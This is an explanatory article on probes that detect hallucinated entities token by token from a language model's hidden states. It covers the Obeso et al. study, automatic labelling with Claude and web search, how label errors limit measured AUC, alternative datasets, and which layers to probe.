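# Detecting hallucinations token by token from a language model's hidden states

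## What a hallucination probe is and where the idea came from

A hallucination probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and estimates how likely each token of the model's text is to be hallucinated, without looking anything up. Hallucination here means generated content that reads plausibly but is false or has no basis. Mostly, the text conflicts with facts about the world rather than with a document the user supplied. Probes usually target fabricated entities, meaning names, dates, numbers, places or citations that do not exist or are wrong in context.

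When a long answer contains errors, usually only some of its details are wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025), the main study of probes on long text, prints an example from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. The model was asked about the facts behind *Riley v. California*, a 2014 US Supreme Court decision on police searches of mobile phones. It gave the correct case citation, petitioner and city, but then dated the shooting behind the arrest to April 13, 2010, named the victim as Jonathan M. Madero and described the seized phone as a BlackBerry Curve 8330. Nothing in the wording shows which details are true and which are invented. A second model checked the answer by web search and found sources that date the shooting to August 2, 2009, call the victim Webster and mention a phone but not its make.

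A probe attaches a number between 0 and 1 to every token of such an answer, a token being a word or a fragment of one. In the published picture of the Riley answer, yellow shading marks the tokens that score 0.4 or more, and the shade deepens with the score. With numbers made up for illustration, the stretch about the phone might look like this:

| Token | a | Black | Berry | Curve | 833 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
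| Score | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The tokens from "Black" to the final "0" form a span, the run of consecutive tokens that makes up one entity. Obeso and colleagues give a span the highest score of any token in it, a rule known as span-max, so this span scores 0.88. They take the maximum because an error is often in only one or two tokens, such as the last digits of a year, while the rest of the phrase is harmless.

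### From hidden state to probability

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for that token, drawing on the tokens before it. This list is called the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. The model uses the final layer's output to compute probabilities for the next token, picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

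The simplest probe takes the hidden state h at one chosen layer and computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Take a toy hidden state of three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 1) and b = −1. The weighted sum is 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.6, adding b leaves 1.6, and the sigmoid of 1.6 is about 0.83. Training means feeding in many hidden states with labels, 1 for fabricated and 0 for supported, and adjusting w and b until p comes out high for the former and low for the latter. On Llama 2 7B that is 4,097 numbers to learn, against roughly seven billion in the model.

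A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the values in a hidden state and leaves the model unchanged. Some researchers replace the weighted sum with a small neural network. Others train a LoRA probe, which combines a linear probe with small weight matrices (low-rank adapters) added to the model. The adapters change the hidden states that the probe reads and can also change the model's text.

The score p can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated: for example, about nine in ten of the tokens that score 0.9 should be fabricated. A probe can rank fabrications above true details quite well without being calibrated. Its scores are then useful for ordering tokens and setting thresholds, but not as a literal degree of risk.

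### Who can run a probe, and when

A probe is a form of white-box detection because it reads hidden states, which requires access to the model's internals. Outside researchers therefore work on open-weight models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, while only the developer could attach a probe to a closed model. Black-box detection uses only the model's text or other outputs. Examples include asking the model whether its answer is correct, or sampling several answers and measuring how much their meanings differ, as semantic entropy does. *Truth is Universal* (2024) makes the same distinction between methods of detecting a model's lies. Probes can still be used on text from a closed model (the generator) by feeding the text through another model (the reader model) and probing the reader's hidden states, though this requires running a second model.

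When the probe reads the hidden states of the same model that generates the text, it adds almost no computation, because the model has to compute those states anyway. This makes it possible to score tokens while the model is still writing, which is called streaming detection. However, a token's hidden state exists only once the model has chosen that token and begun to process it, so the score for "8330" comes just too late to prevent "8330", but in time to stop what follows.

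The established alternatives for long text, such as SAFE and FActScore, check an answer after it is finished. They split it into separate claims, search for evidence on each and have a model judge the result. Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence can yield tens of claims, and each may take several searches.

Timing is also the main reason for concentrating on entities. A name or a date has a clear start and end in the text, and someone preparing training data can check it and mark exactly those tokens as supported or fabricated. A claim usually isn't true or false until its sentence is complete. The pipelines also rewrite claims as self-contained statements, which makes it unclear which of the original tokens contained the error. The drawback of the entity approach is that a false statement can consist entirely of real entities. The academy and the year in "Elected to the National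 Academy of Sciences in 1946" are both real, so if the statement is false, the error is in linking them to a particular person.

In practice, the labels and probes sometimes go beyond the definition and pick up broader claims that match no single entity. Obeso and colleagues give the example of the Riley answer, which places the arrest "at his residence in San Diego". San Diego is correct, but the residence is invented.

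### Measuring a probe

Two measures recur in this literature, and ten entities are enough to show how they work. Suppose four are fabricated and six supported, and a probe gives them these scores (invented again):

| Score | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | fabricated | fabricated | supported | fabricated | supported | fabricated | supported | supported | supported | supported |

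AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fabricated entity scores higher than a randomly chosen supported one. The four fabricated and six supported entities form 24 pairs. The fabricated entities at 0.92 and 0.81 each outscore all six supported ones, the one at 0.55 outscores five, and the one at 0.30 outscores four. The fabricated entity therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.875. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

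Recall at 10% false positives is the share of fabricated items that the probe catches when its threshold wrongly flags at most one supported item in ten. With six supported entities, a single false alarm is a rate of 17%, so the threshold must be above 0.62 to avoid flagging any of them. Two of the four fabrications score above that, so recall is 50%. The same ten scores give an AUC of 0.875, which sounds much better than missing half the fabrications.

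Neither measure depends on how common fabrications are, but the share of flags that are correct does. In a text with 1,000 entities, 100 of them fabricated, a probe with 70% recall at a 10% false positive rate would flag 70 fabrications and 90 true details, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

### How often models still fabricate

The rate of fabrication varies greatly with the question. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, without web search, on LongFact, a set of prompts about well-documented topics. The paper's own benchmark, which is meant to be difficult, has 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding. A simulated user asks two follow-up questions, and the model is instructed to cite sources. Outside coding, a judging model extracts individual claims, fetches the cited source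 in full where possible, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or does not support the content. In coding, the whole response counts as hallucinated if it contains one invented package, import or function call.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | not tested |
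| DeepSeek-Reasoner (V3.2) | 76.8% | not tested |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | 77.1% | not tested |
| Kimi K2 thinking | 80.1% | not tested |

The last three are open-weight models, the kind to which an outsider could attach a probe, and they did worse than the closed flagships.

These percentages overstate how many claims are false, because a true claim with an unhelpful citation counts as an error. They also combine errors that an entity probe should catch with others that it may not. On the research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 without web search gave a wrong reference in 38.6% of claims and content that the source did not support in 83.9%. Web search cut these rates to 7.0% and 29.5%. An invented reference is a fabricated entity, but a claim that attributes invented findings to a real paper often contains no single wrong entity. Even a perfect entity detector would therefore probably miss many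 of the errors that HalluHard counts.

The same study also found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared in later ones, which is a reason to catch them early. In a separate set of 350 short questions, models tended to decline when the artwork or paper was wholly fictitious, but to answer wrongly when it was real and obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items appear in the training data enough to encourage a guess.

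Newer figures measure different things and can't be compared directly with HalluHard's, but they suggest that hallucination was still a problem in the spring of 2026. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models against a controlled reference world. On its twelve hardest settings, GPT-5.5 with thinking hallucinated at a rate of 17.1% and Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking at 17.8%, both worse than the older o3 at 15.5%. The Decoder (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on only about 45% of a hundred plausible-sounding nonsense questions. For AA-Omniscience, a test of expert knowledge, Live in the Future gives secondhand hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. Those rates cover only the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so they reflect its tendency to guess rather than the overall share of false answers.

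### From questions to statements to long text

The idea behind probes began with the question of whether a language model can predict if it will answer correctly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to make this prediction before generating an answer. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the training target. They added an extra output, a "value head", that produced a score at the last token of the question, and trained it along with the entire model. On unseen questions from the same trivia set, the largest model's score separated questions it could answer from those it could not with an AUC of 0.864.

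The score rose when the prompt included relevant information. For an obscure question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it was 18% without context and 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article preceded the question. The results were weaker on unfamiliar tasks. After training on trivia alone, the AUC was 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on a story-completion task and 0.624 on mathematical word problems.

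Kadavath and colleagues also recognized that such a score might reflect only how hard a question is for any model, and nothing about the particular model. They tested this with two models of equal size but different training data, using trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's score averaged 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. Model B's score averaged 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. Each model's average was higher on the questions it got right, but the differences were small, and much of the score may well have reflected general difficulty.

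Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used statements instead of questions and did not modify the model. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, making most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They ran each sentence through the model and used a small neural network to classify it as true or false from the hidden state at its final word. To discourage the network from learning features specific to one topic, they trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b, an earlier open model from Meta, and 83% with Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving OPT a few labelled examples and asking it whether a statement was true yielded about 54% accuracy.

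The method was less accurate on the model's own writing. On 245 sentences that OPT had generated, accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and rose to at most 71% after Azaria and Mitchell tuned the threshold on part of the data. GPT-4 scored 84% just by reading the same sentences. Azaria and Mitchell also explained why longer answers are harder to check. As a model keeps writing, its hidden states come to reflect both correct and incorrect material, so a classifier must isolate the latest statement. They proposed subtracting the activations recorded after the previous statement, but did not test this.

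Over the next two years, researchers moved to simpler classifiers and longer texts. *Truth is Universal* describes how later researchers separated true from false statements with linear classifiers, which suggests that a weighted sum may be enough. Most work on hallucination still dealt with short answers, where each response makes one claim that is either right or wrong. In 2024 CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on spans within longer outputs, but for tasks such as summarisation, where an error is a departure from the supplied document. In *HalluEntity* (2025), Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues argued that scores for whole sentences or paragraphs cannot locate the fabricated part of a partly true answer, and published 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5 with labels on individual entities. Obeso and colleagues adopted this entity-level framing the same year to train probes that score every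 token of a long answer against world knowledge.

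## How tokens get their labels

Training a probe on long text requires thousands of answers with the fabricated tokens marked. Marking them by hand is slow, because a person has to look up every name, date and figure in texts that may contain dozens of each. Hand-labelled collections have therefore stayed small. *HalluEntity*, for example, has 157 biographies and is used for testing rather than training. Obeso and colleagues instead used a stronger language model with a search engine to mark the tokens, then checked the labels in several ways.

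### From a prompt to a labelled token

The pipeline starts with questions that lead a model to state many checkable facts. The existing set, LongFact, has 2,280 questions, but Obeso and colleagues found that these often drew vague, generic answers, so they built LongFact++, which is ten times larger and has four kinds of prompt. Most of its prompts cover narrow topics. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet proposed 1,000 subjects, such as the molecular mechanisms by which herpesviruses copy their DNA, and a model then wrote 20 questions on each. Another 500 prompts ask for biographies, about 1,000 ask about research topics and request references, and 500 ask for the facts behind landmark US court cases. Less famous cases would have been a harder test, but models often refused to discuss them, which left no details to label.

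The target model then answers each question, which is followed by an instruction to give as many specific names, numbers, dates and places as possible. This yields more entities per answer, and probably more fabrication, than ordinary use would. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B each answered 8,000 long-form prompts for training. Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral Small 24B answered 2,000 each. Another 3,000 short trivia answers from the two Llama models bring the total to about 25,000 samples.

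Next, Claude Sonnet 4 reads each question and answer with web search switched on. Its instructions tell it to look for people, organisations, locations, dates, events, statistics and citations. For each one, Claude copies out the shortest piece of text that contains the entity, searches for evidence, and returns the piece with a brief note and one of three labels:

- "Supported", if it can verify the entity;
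- "Not Supported", if the entity appears to be invented or wrong;
- "Insufficient Information", if it cannot tell.

Under these instructions, Claude should label a real journal as an error if the cited article never appeared in it. Claude should also overlook small technicalities, and choose the third label rather than guess about highly specific or obscure claims.

Obeso and colleagues then count both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as fabricated. This is a cautious choice, but a true detail can be labeled fabricated just because there is little about it on the web. A probe trained on these labels may learn to flag obscure details as well as false ones.

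The last step puts the labels back onto the text. Claude sometimes hallucinates spans that aren't in the answer it is checking. For example, Obeso and colleagues say it might correct the size of an investment by Accel Partners in Facebook when the answer never mentioned Accel Partners. A program therefore searches the original answer for an exact match to each span Claude returns, and discards any span it cannot find. This removes invented spans but doesn't check whether the remaining spans are labeled correctly.

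Every token inside a fabricated span gets the label 1. Tokens inside supported spans or outside any span get 0. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "She moved to Geneva in 1962", where the city is right and the year is wrong. If Claude marks both entities correctly, the tokens of "1962" get 1 and the rest get 0. If Claude doesn't mark the year as a span, the tokens of "1962" also get 0 because they fall outside any span.

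Labeling the short trivia answers required no search, because the correct answers are known. The model answered each question five times, a judging model graded the answers, and Obeso and colleagues kept only the questions with five right answers or five wrong ones. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the questions the model gets right only some of the time. Those are probably the hardest for any detector, so high scores on this trivia set likely overstate how well the probe works.

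### How many of the labels are right

A human annotator checked 50 randomly chosen spans by web search, without seeing Claude's labels, and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, about 71% to 92% by Wilson's method. The check covered only spans that Claude had picked out, so it doesn't measure how many errors Claude overlooked.

To measure that, Obeso and colleagues made texts with known errors. They took passages from Wikipedia, had a model rephrase them as conversation so that Claude could not recognise the wording, and had a model insert subtle mistakes such as wrong dates, altered numbers and misattributed quotations. The pipeline found 729 of the 904 errors inserted in 100 such texts, or 80.6%. It also wrongly labelled as fabricated 15.8% of the spans it extracted from unchanged text.

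These rates sound tolerable until one asks how many of the *positive* labels are correct. Take 100 entities, 20 of them fabricated:

| | 20 fabricated entities | 80 correct entities |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fabricated | 16.1 | 12.6 |
| Labelled supported, or not marked at all | 3.9 | 67.4 |

Of the 28.7 entities labelled fabricated, only 16.1 (56%) really are. In general, if a fraction q of entities is fabricated, the fraction of positive labels that are correct is 0.806q / (0.806q + 0.158(1 − q)). This is 84% when half of the entities are fabricated and 36% when one in ten is. The example assumes that Claude extracts every correct entity. If it also skips a fifth of those, the figure for 20 fabricated entities in 100 rises to 61%.

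The human check does not contradict this. In the example, Claude's label is right for about 87% of the spans it marks, close to the 84% the annotator found. Most entities are true and easy to confirm, so overall agreement can be high even when a large proportion of the positive labels are wrong, and positives are the class the probe is supposed to learn.

Whenever one of Claude's spans overlapped an inserted error, Claude labelled it as fabricated (729 of 729). The 175 misses were all errors that it never picked out for checking. Training treats these as background tokens, which get a tenth of the weight of entity tokens, so a missed fabrication distorts the probe's training less than a true detail that Claude labels as fabricated.

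Results may be worse on real answers. Obeso and colleagues note that Wikipedia facts are probably easier to verify than what models invent, and that natural hallucinations are often subtler than inserted ones. On the other hand, the rephrasing step could have introduced errors, in which case some flags counted as wrong would be correct, although the researchers did not observe this.

Claude Opus 4, a larger model, also relabelled 224 of the test answers from Llama-3.1-8B as a second annotator. Against its labels, the AUC of the Llama-3.1-8B probe was 0.923 instead of 0.910, and that of the Llama-3.3-70B probe was 0.941 instead of 0.933. The results depend little on which of the two models does the labelling. But both models come from Anthropic and rely on web search, so they are likely to fail on many of the same entities. For example, both would label a detail "Insufficient Information"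 if no search could find it.

### When no single entity is wrong

The pipeline is meant to produce minimal spans, and it mostly does. In Llama-3.1-8B's answers to LongFact++ prompts, the median span is 5 tokens long and nine in ten have 13 or fewer. Dates, people and organisations are the most common types. A random sample includes "Steve Woolgar", "43.5 meters" and "February 15, 2011".

The same sample includes "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The entities here are real, but the text may state a false relation between them. In such cases, Claude has no single entity to mark and tends to mark the whole clause. Obeso and colleagues accept this because a strict definition of an entity would leave out these errors altogether.

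Labeling a whole clause as fabricated gives every token in it a 1, including the tokens of a correct name. A probe trained to give all of them a high score would learn to treat a real senator's name as fabricated. The training loss reduces this problem because it requires only one high-scoring token in each fabricated span. It cannot make the labels consistent, because Claude judges case by case whether to mark a false relation as a long span, a short one or not at all.

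Annotators also disagree about where a hallucination begins and ends. In RAGTruth, a hand-labelled collection of answers written from supplied documents, two annotators read each response. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) reports that they agreed in 91.8% of cases on whether a response contained a hallucination, but in only 78.8% at the span level. A token-level score therefore depends partly on where annotators drew the boundaries, even when they agree that there is an error.

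### Using Wikipedia as the answer key

One way to avoid search, the most resource-intensive part of the pipeline, is to start from a text that already contains the answer. *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this without annotators. Its method, MIND, cuts off a Wikipedia article just before a randomly chosen entity that appears after the first sentence. The target model continues the text, and MIND keeps the continuation up to the end of its first sentence. MIND labels the continuation 0 if it begins with the article's entity, and 1 if it begins with something else and the entity appears nowhere in it. The model's hidden states during the continuation become the training input.

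Suppose an article reads "After the war she taught chemistry in Leeds", and MIND cuts it before "Leeds". Under this rule, the continuation "Manchester" gets a 1, probably correctly. "Leeds until her death in 1958" gets a 0, even if the year is invented, and "secondary schools" gets a 1, although it may be true. The continuation "the city of Leeds" gets no label because it meets neither condition.

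MIND's labels thus record whether the model reproduced the article, which is not always the same as whether the continuation is true. The labelling errors are unlikely to be random, because a model will depart from the article most often where many continuations would fit. A classifier trained on these labels can therefore do well partly by recognising such places. Each label also covers the whole continuation and doesn't identify which token was wrong.

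These automatic labels have the advantage that anyone who can run an open model can produce them for it. For testing, Su and colleagues instead collected more than 3,300 sentences from six open models with between 6 and 40 billion parameters, and had two people check each sentence against Wikipedia and then Google. They kept only the sentences on which both people agreed, which makes the labels reliable but leaves out the doubtful cases. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that compares detectors across many settings, included MIND but replaced MIND's automatic labels with its own, because the original labels are tied to the setting they come from.

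Rykov and colleagues also start from Wikipedia, but they ask models questions instead of cutting sentences. For their dataset, PsiloQA, GPT-4o read a passage and wrote three questions of varying difficulty, with correct answers. Twenty-four models then answered the questions without seeing the passage. GPT-4o compared each answer with the passage and the correct answer, and tagged the words that conflicted with them. Filters removed 6,575 samples, including refusals, questions that make no sense without the passage, and answers whose text GPT-4o had altered while tagging. The training set has 63,792 answers in 14 languages, and GPT-4o's labelling cost an estimated $535. Rykov and colleagues estimate that hand-labelling the much smaller question-answering part of RAGTruth cost about $3,000.

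Three people marked 100 of the English answers for comparison with GPT-4o. Overlap is the number of characters that both sides marked, divided by the number that either side marked. Two annotators overlapped by 76.8% on average, and GPT-4o overlapped with the combined marks of all three by 71.0%. Given the passage, GPT-4o therefore did only a little worse than another person would.

GPT-4o has no search, so it can mistake a true detail for a discrepancy when the passage leaves that detail out. The questions are also short and hard, and roughly four in five answers contain an error, so the mix of correct and incorrect content is very different from that in an ordinary long answer.

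When a weak model writes the answers, most of the text can end up marked as hallucinated. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, used the part of PsiloQA written by TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. In their test set, 59% of tokens fell inside hallucinated spans, and the average span was 27 tokens long. They trained a small neural network to find the tokens that continue a span after its first token, and it reached an F1 score of 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall. But flagging every token would already give an F1 of 0.73, because 57% of the tokens belong to that class. On the first tokens of spans, which are rare, the same network scored 0.32. With labels like these, a detector can score well by flagging most tokens, so a high score reveals little about whether it can find the point where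 an answer goes wrong.

### Natural and inserted errors

Inserting errors into correct text would take much less work, because the location of each error is then known. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on such errors, and it was much less accurate on the model's own sentences. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues tested the difference directly in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023).

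They used three tasks in which a response must stick to supplied information: summarising a news article, continuing a conversation using a given fact, and describing a restaurant from a list of attributes. For natural errors, they had Llama 2 13B write the responses. For inserted errors, they took correct responses written by people and made them wrong. In the news task, they used summaries that others had edited. In the other two, they changed the source instead of the response. For example, deleting the attribute that identifies Clowns as a pub made a description of "Clowns pub" unsupported.

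Three annotators checked each of Llama's responses and marked the smallest piece of text that would have to change to make the response faithful. A token counted as hallucinated if at least two annotators had marked it. CH-Wang and colleagues then trained one set of probes on natural errors and another on inserted errors, and tested each set on both kinds. The table gives F1 scores for deciding whether a response contains any hallucination. The last column gives the F1 score for random flagging on natural errors, at the flagging rate that maximizes it.

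| Task | Natural → natural | Inserted → natural | Natural → inserted | Inserted → inserted | Random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

Probes trained and tested on inserted errors score as high as 0.99. On natural errors their scores fall on every task, and on the restaurant task the probe does no better than random flagging. CH-Wang and colleagues matched the sizes of the two training sets for conversation and restaurants, so a shortage of data does not explain the drop on those tasks. The news result is harder to interpret because the set of edited summaries was smaller and its makers followed different annotation instructions. These differences may account for some of the loss and for the score of 0.17.

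One likely reason for the gap is that the model is processing a person's text when errors are inserted, but its own text when they are natural. In the natural case, it has just failed to find or use the right information, and any traces of that failure would be missing from the hidden states for inserted errors. CH-Wang and colleagues also cite earlier findings that artificial errors are worded differently from real ones. Under either explanation, a probe trained on inserted errors can learn to detect tampering. CH-Wang and colleagues' results concern departures from a supplied source, so the gap may differ in size for facts about the world. But the results support Obeso and colleagues' decision to label what models actually write and keep inserted errors for auditing the annotator.

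### Merging the marks of several models

Several weaker annotators may be enough when a stronger one is too expensive. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) labelled solutions to mathematical problems this way in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detectors, called TokenHD, are small language models that read the finished text. The labelling method would also work for probes on the hidden states of the model that wrote the text.

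GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini acted as critics. Each critic read a solution several times and quoted the fragments it considered wrong. Critics often paraphrase instead of quoting exactly, so Min and colleagues had a model revise each fragment until it matched the text, which worked for 98.1% of fragments on average. Obeso and colleagues instead discard spans that don't match.

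Averaging each critic's readings gives every token four numbers between 0 and 1, one per critic. The token's label is a weighted sum of these numbers. Min and colleagues chose the weights that minimise the squared difference between this sum and reference labels from more capable models. In an invented example, critics with weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 give a token 1, 0, 0.5 and 1, so its label is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.7. The detector trains directly on the 0.7, so a token the critics dispute counts for less than one on which they all agree.

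The critics vary widely in quality. For the final evaluation, Min and colleagues averaged the marks from GPT-5 and o3 and used the result as the reference. On incorrect solutions from Math-500, a standard set of competition problems, o4-mini reached a token-level F1 of 71.4 out of 100, QwQ-32B 55.1, GPT-4.1 46.6 and the DeepSeek model 44.0. On correct solutions, all four left at least 98% of the tokens unmarked, so they rarely raise false alarms there. They have more trouble marking the right tokens in incorrect solutions. GPT-5 and o3 themselves scored only 86.7 and 82.0, even though each had supplied half of the reference.

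Merging the critics' opinions helps with mistakes they make independently but not with mistakes they share. Shared mistakes may be common for facts about the world, because the models learn from much the same text and none of the critics looks anything up. In mathematics, a critic can rework a step, and the final answer provides an outside check. Min and colleagues discarded every solution that had a wrong final answer but no marked error. A biography has no final answer to check. If all four critics have learned the same wrong birth year, a detector trained on their labels will learn to accept it.

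### How wrong labels limit the measured score

Label errors affect the test as well as the training, because the test labels usually come from the same process. Let a be the share of labelled fabrications that are actually correct, and b the share of labelled supported entities that are actually fabricated. If the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the probe's scores, then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5).

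The worked example above had a = 0.44, and b was 0 because Claude correctly labelled every inserted error it picked out. With these values, a perfect probe, with a true AUC of 1, would have a measured AUC of only 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.78.

Yet the best probe that Obeso and colleagues trained for Llama-3.3-70B scores about 0.90 on LongFact answers. By the formula, at most about a fifth of the positive labels can then be wrong. Fabrications may be more common in the data than one in five. At the audited error rates, about 44% of entities would have to be fabricated for even a perfect probe to score 0.90. Claude may also wrongly flag fewer true details in real answers than in the artificial texts, though Obeso and colleagues expect real answers to be harder to verify.

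Another possible explanation is that the labelling mistakes and the probe's scores are related. If Claude tends to mark obscure true details as fabricated, a probe can learn the same tendency from the training labels and be scored as correct when it repeats those mistakes on the test set. The comparison with Claude Opus 4 makes a labelling tendency specific to Sonnet a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out one that both models share.

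The results of CH-Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about human labels. They asked another professional annotator, who had studied the training labels, to label the test responses. On news summaries, this expert scored an F1 of 0.55 against the official labels, while the best probe scored 0.75. They describe this as surpassing a human expert, but some of the probe's lead may come from having learned the original annotators' conventions rather than from finding more errors. The original annotators agreed least on this task, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

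Missed errors also distort the results. Obeso and colleagues score only the spans that Claude picked out, so a recall of 70% means the probe detected 70% of the fabrications Claude found. If Claude misses a fifth of the fabrications in real answers, as it did in the artificial texts, the evaluation doesn't measure how well the probe detects that fifth.

Checking a large sample of the positive labels by hand would show how many are real errors. The human audit covered 50 spans, with a mix of positive and negative labels. At the rates in the worked example, only about 15 would have been marked as fabricated.

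## Where the probe reads: layer, token position and pooling

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 500-token answer produces 16,000 hidden states, one for each token at each layer. Anyone training a probe has to choose which layer and tokens it reads, and how to combine the scores of several tokens into one score for an entity.

### Choosing a layer

Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, that passes up through the model. Neighbouring layers therefore hold much of the same information. In the first few layers, a token's hidden state contains little information about the surrounding text. In the last few, the model is turning that state into a prediction of the next token, and information that doesn't help the prediction may be lost. This is a common argument for probing the middle layers or somewhat later ones.

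In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers at every layer of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict whether an answer was correct, and found that middle to later layers often worked best. Obeso and colleagues place the probe later, at 95% of the model's depth, rounded down, which is layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. A late position may help LoRA probes, because the adapters sit in all the layers below the probe, so a later probe leaves room for more of them. In a few examples with LoRA probes on the very last layer, the model's own answers became more cautious, which Obeso and colleagues did not see with probes on other layers.

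In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) looked for the best layer to probe in three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model family from 2025. They used trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA), and read the hidden state either just before the answer began or near its end. The table gives the median best layer over the three datasets. The last column, added for comparison, applies the 95% rule to the same models.

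| Model | Layers | Best layer, before the answer | Best layer, after the answer | Layer at 95% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 19 | 19 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 25 | 25 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 53 | 57 | 60 |

The 95% rule gives a layer above the best one in all three models. Obeso and colleagues' choice may still suit single entities, since Mrykhin and Malykh scored whole answers and the best layer may differ between the two tasks. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting from the top of the model instead, because the best layer was between 7 and 11 layers from the end in every model. But the distance varied more between datasets. For probes reading after the answer, the best layer was 15 layers from the end on trivia and 3 on medical questions. With that much variation, trying every layer on held-out data is safer than either rule, and it takes little compute for a linear probe.

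### Reading many layers at once

Another way to avoid choosing a layer is to read all of them. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* with a method called CLAP. It takes the hidden states of the response's final token at every layer and compresses each to 128 numbers. A small transformer then processes the layers as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. It learns how much weight to give each layer for each response and outputs one score.

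Suresh and colleagues tested CLAP on five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the newest being Llama 3.1 8B. CLAP's average AUC was 0.001 to 0.025 higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer, depending on the model. Part of this small gain may come from comparing CLAP with the last layer, which is often not the best one. In tests on subjects the classifiers had not been trained on, Suresh and colleagues also compared CLAP with the single layer that had done best on validation data. CLAP's AUC was 1.3% to 3.6% higher on four of the models and 1.6% lower on Llama 3.1 8B.

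Their results for the original Llama 7B show how much of the gain comes from the extra layers and how much from the attention mechanism:

| What the classifier reads | Trained parameters | AUC, TriviaQA | AUC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, linear | about 4,000 | 0.820 | 0.859 |
| All layers, keeping the highest value in each dimension | about 4,000 | 0.774 | 0.829 |
| All layers, compressed and joined end to end | 528,000 | 0.827 | 0.870 |
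| All layers, CLAP | 1.1 million | 0.820 | 0.866 |

Joining the layers did slightly better than CLAP on both datasets, and neither improved on the last layer by more than about 0.01. Keeping only the highest values did worse than reading one layer, probably because it discards which layer each value came from. Suresh and colleagues argue that attention helps on unfamiliar subjects. But on questions that ask for a city's country, all the multi-layer versions had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58, and CLAP and joined layers differed by about as much as results varied between training runs.

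Gupta and Buscaldi describe two other multi-layer methods. The ICR probe, by Zhang and colleagues, tracks how the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. ACT-ViT, by Bar-Shalom and colleagues, takes the full grid of layers and tokens as input, much like an image, and learns from several language models together. Both methods assess whole responses, so neither locates a fabricated name within a response.

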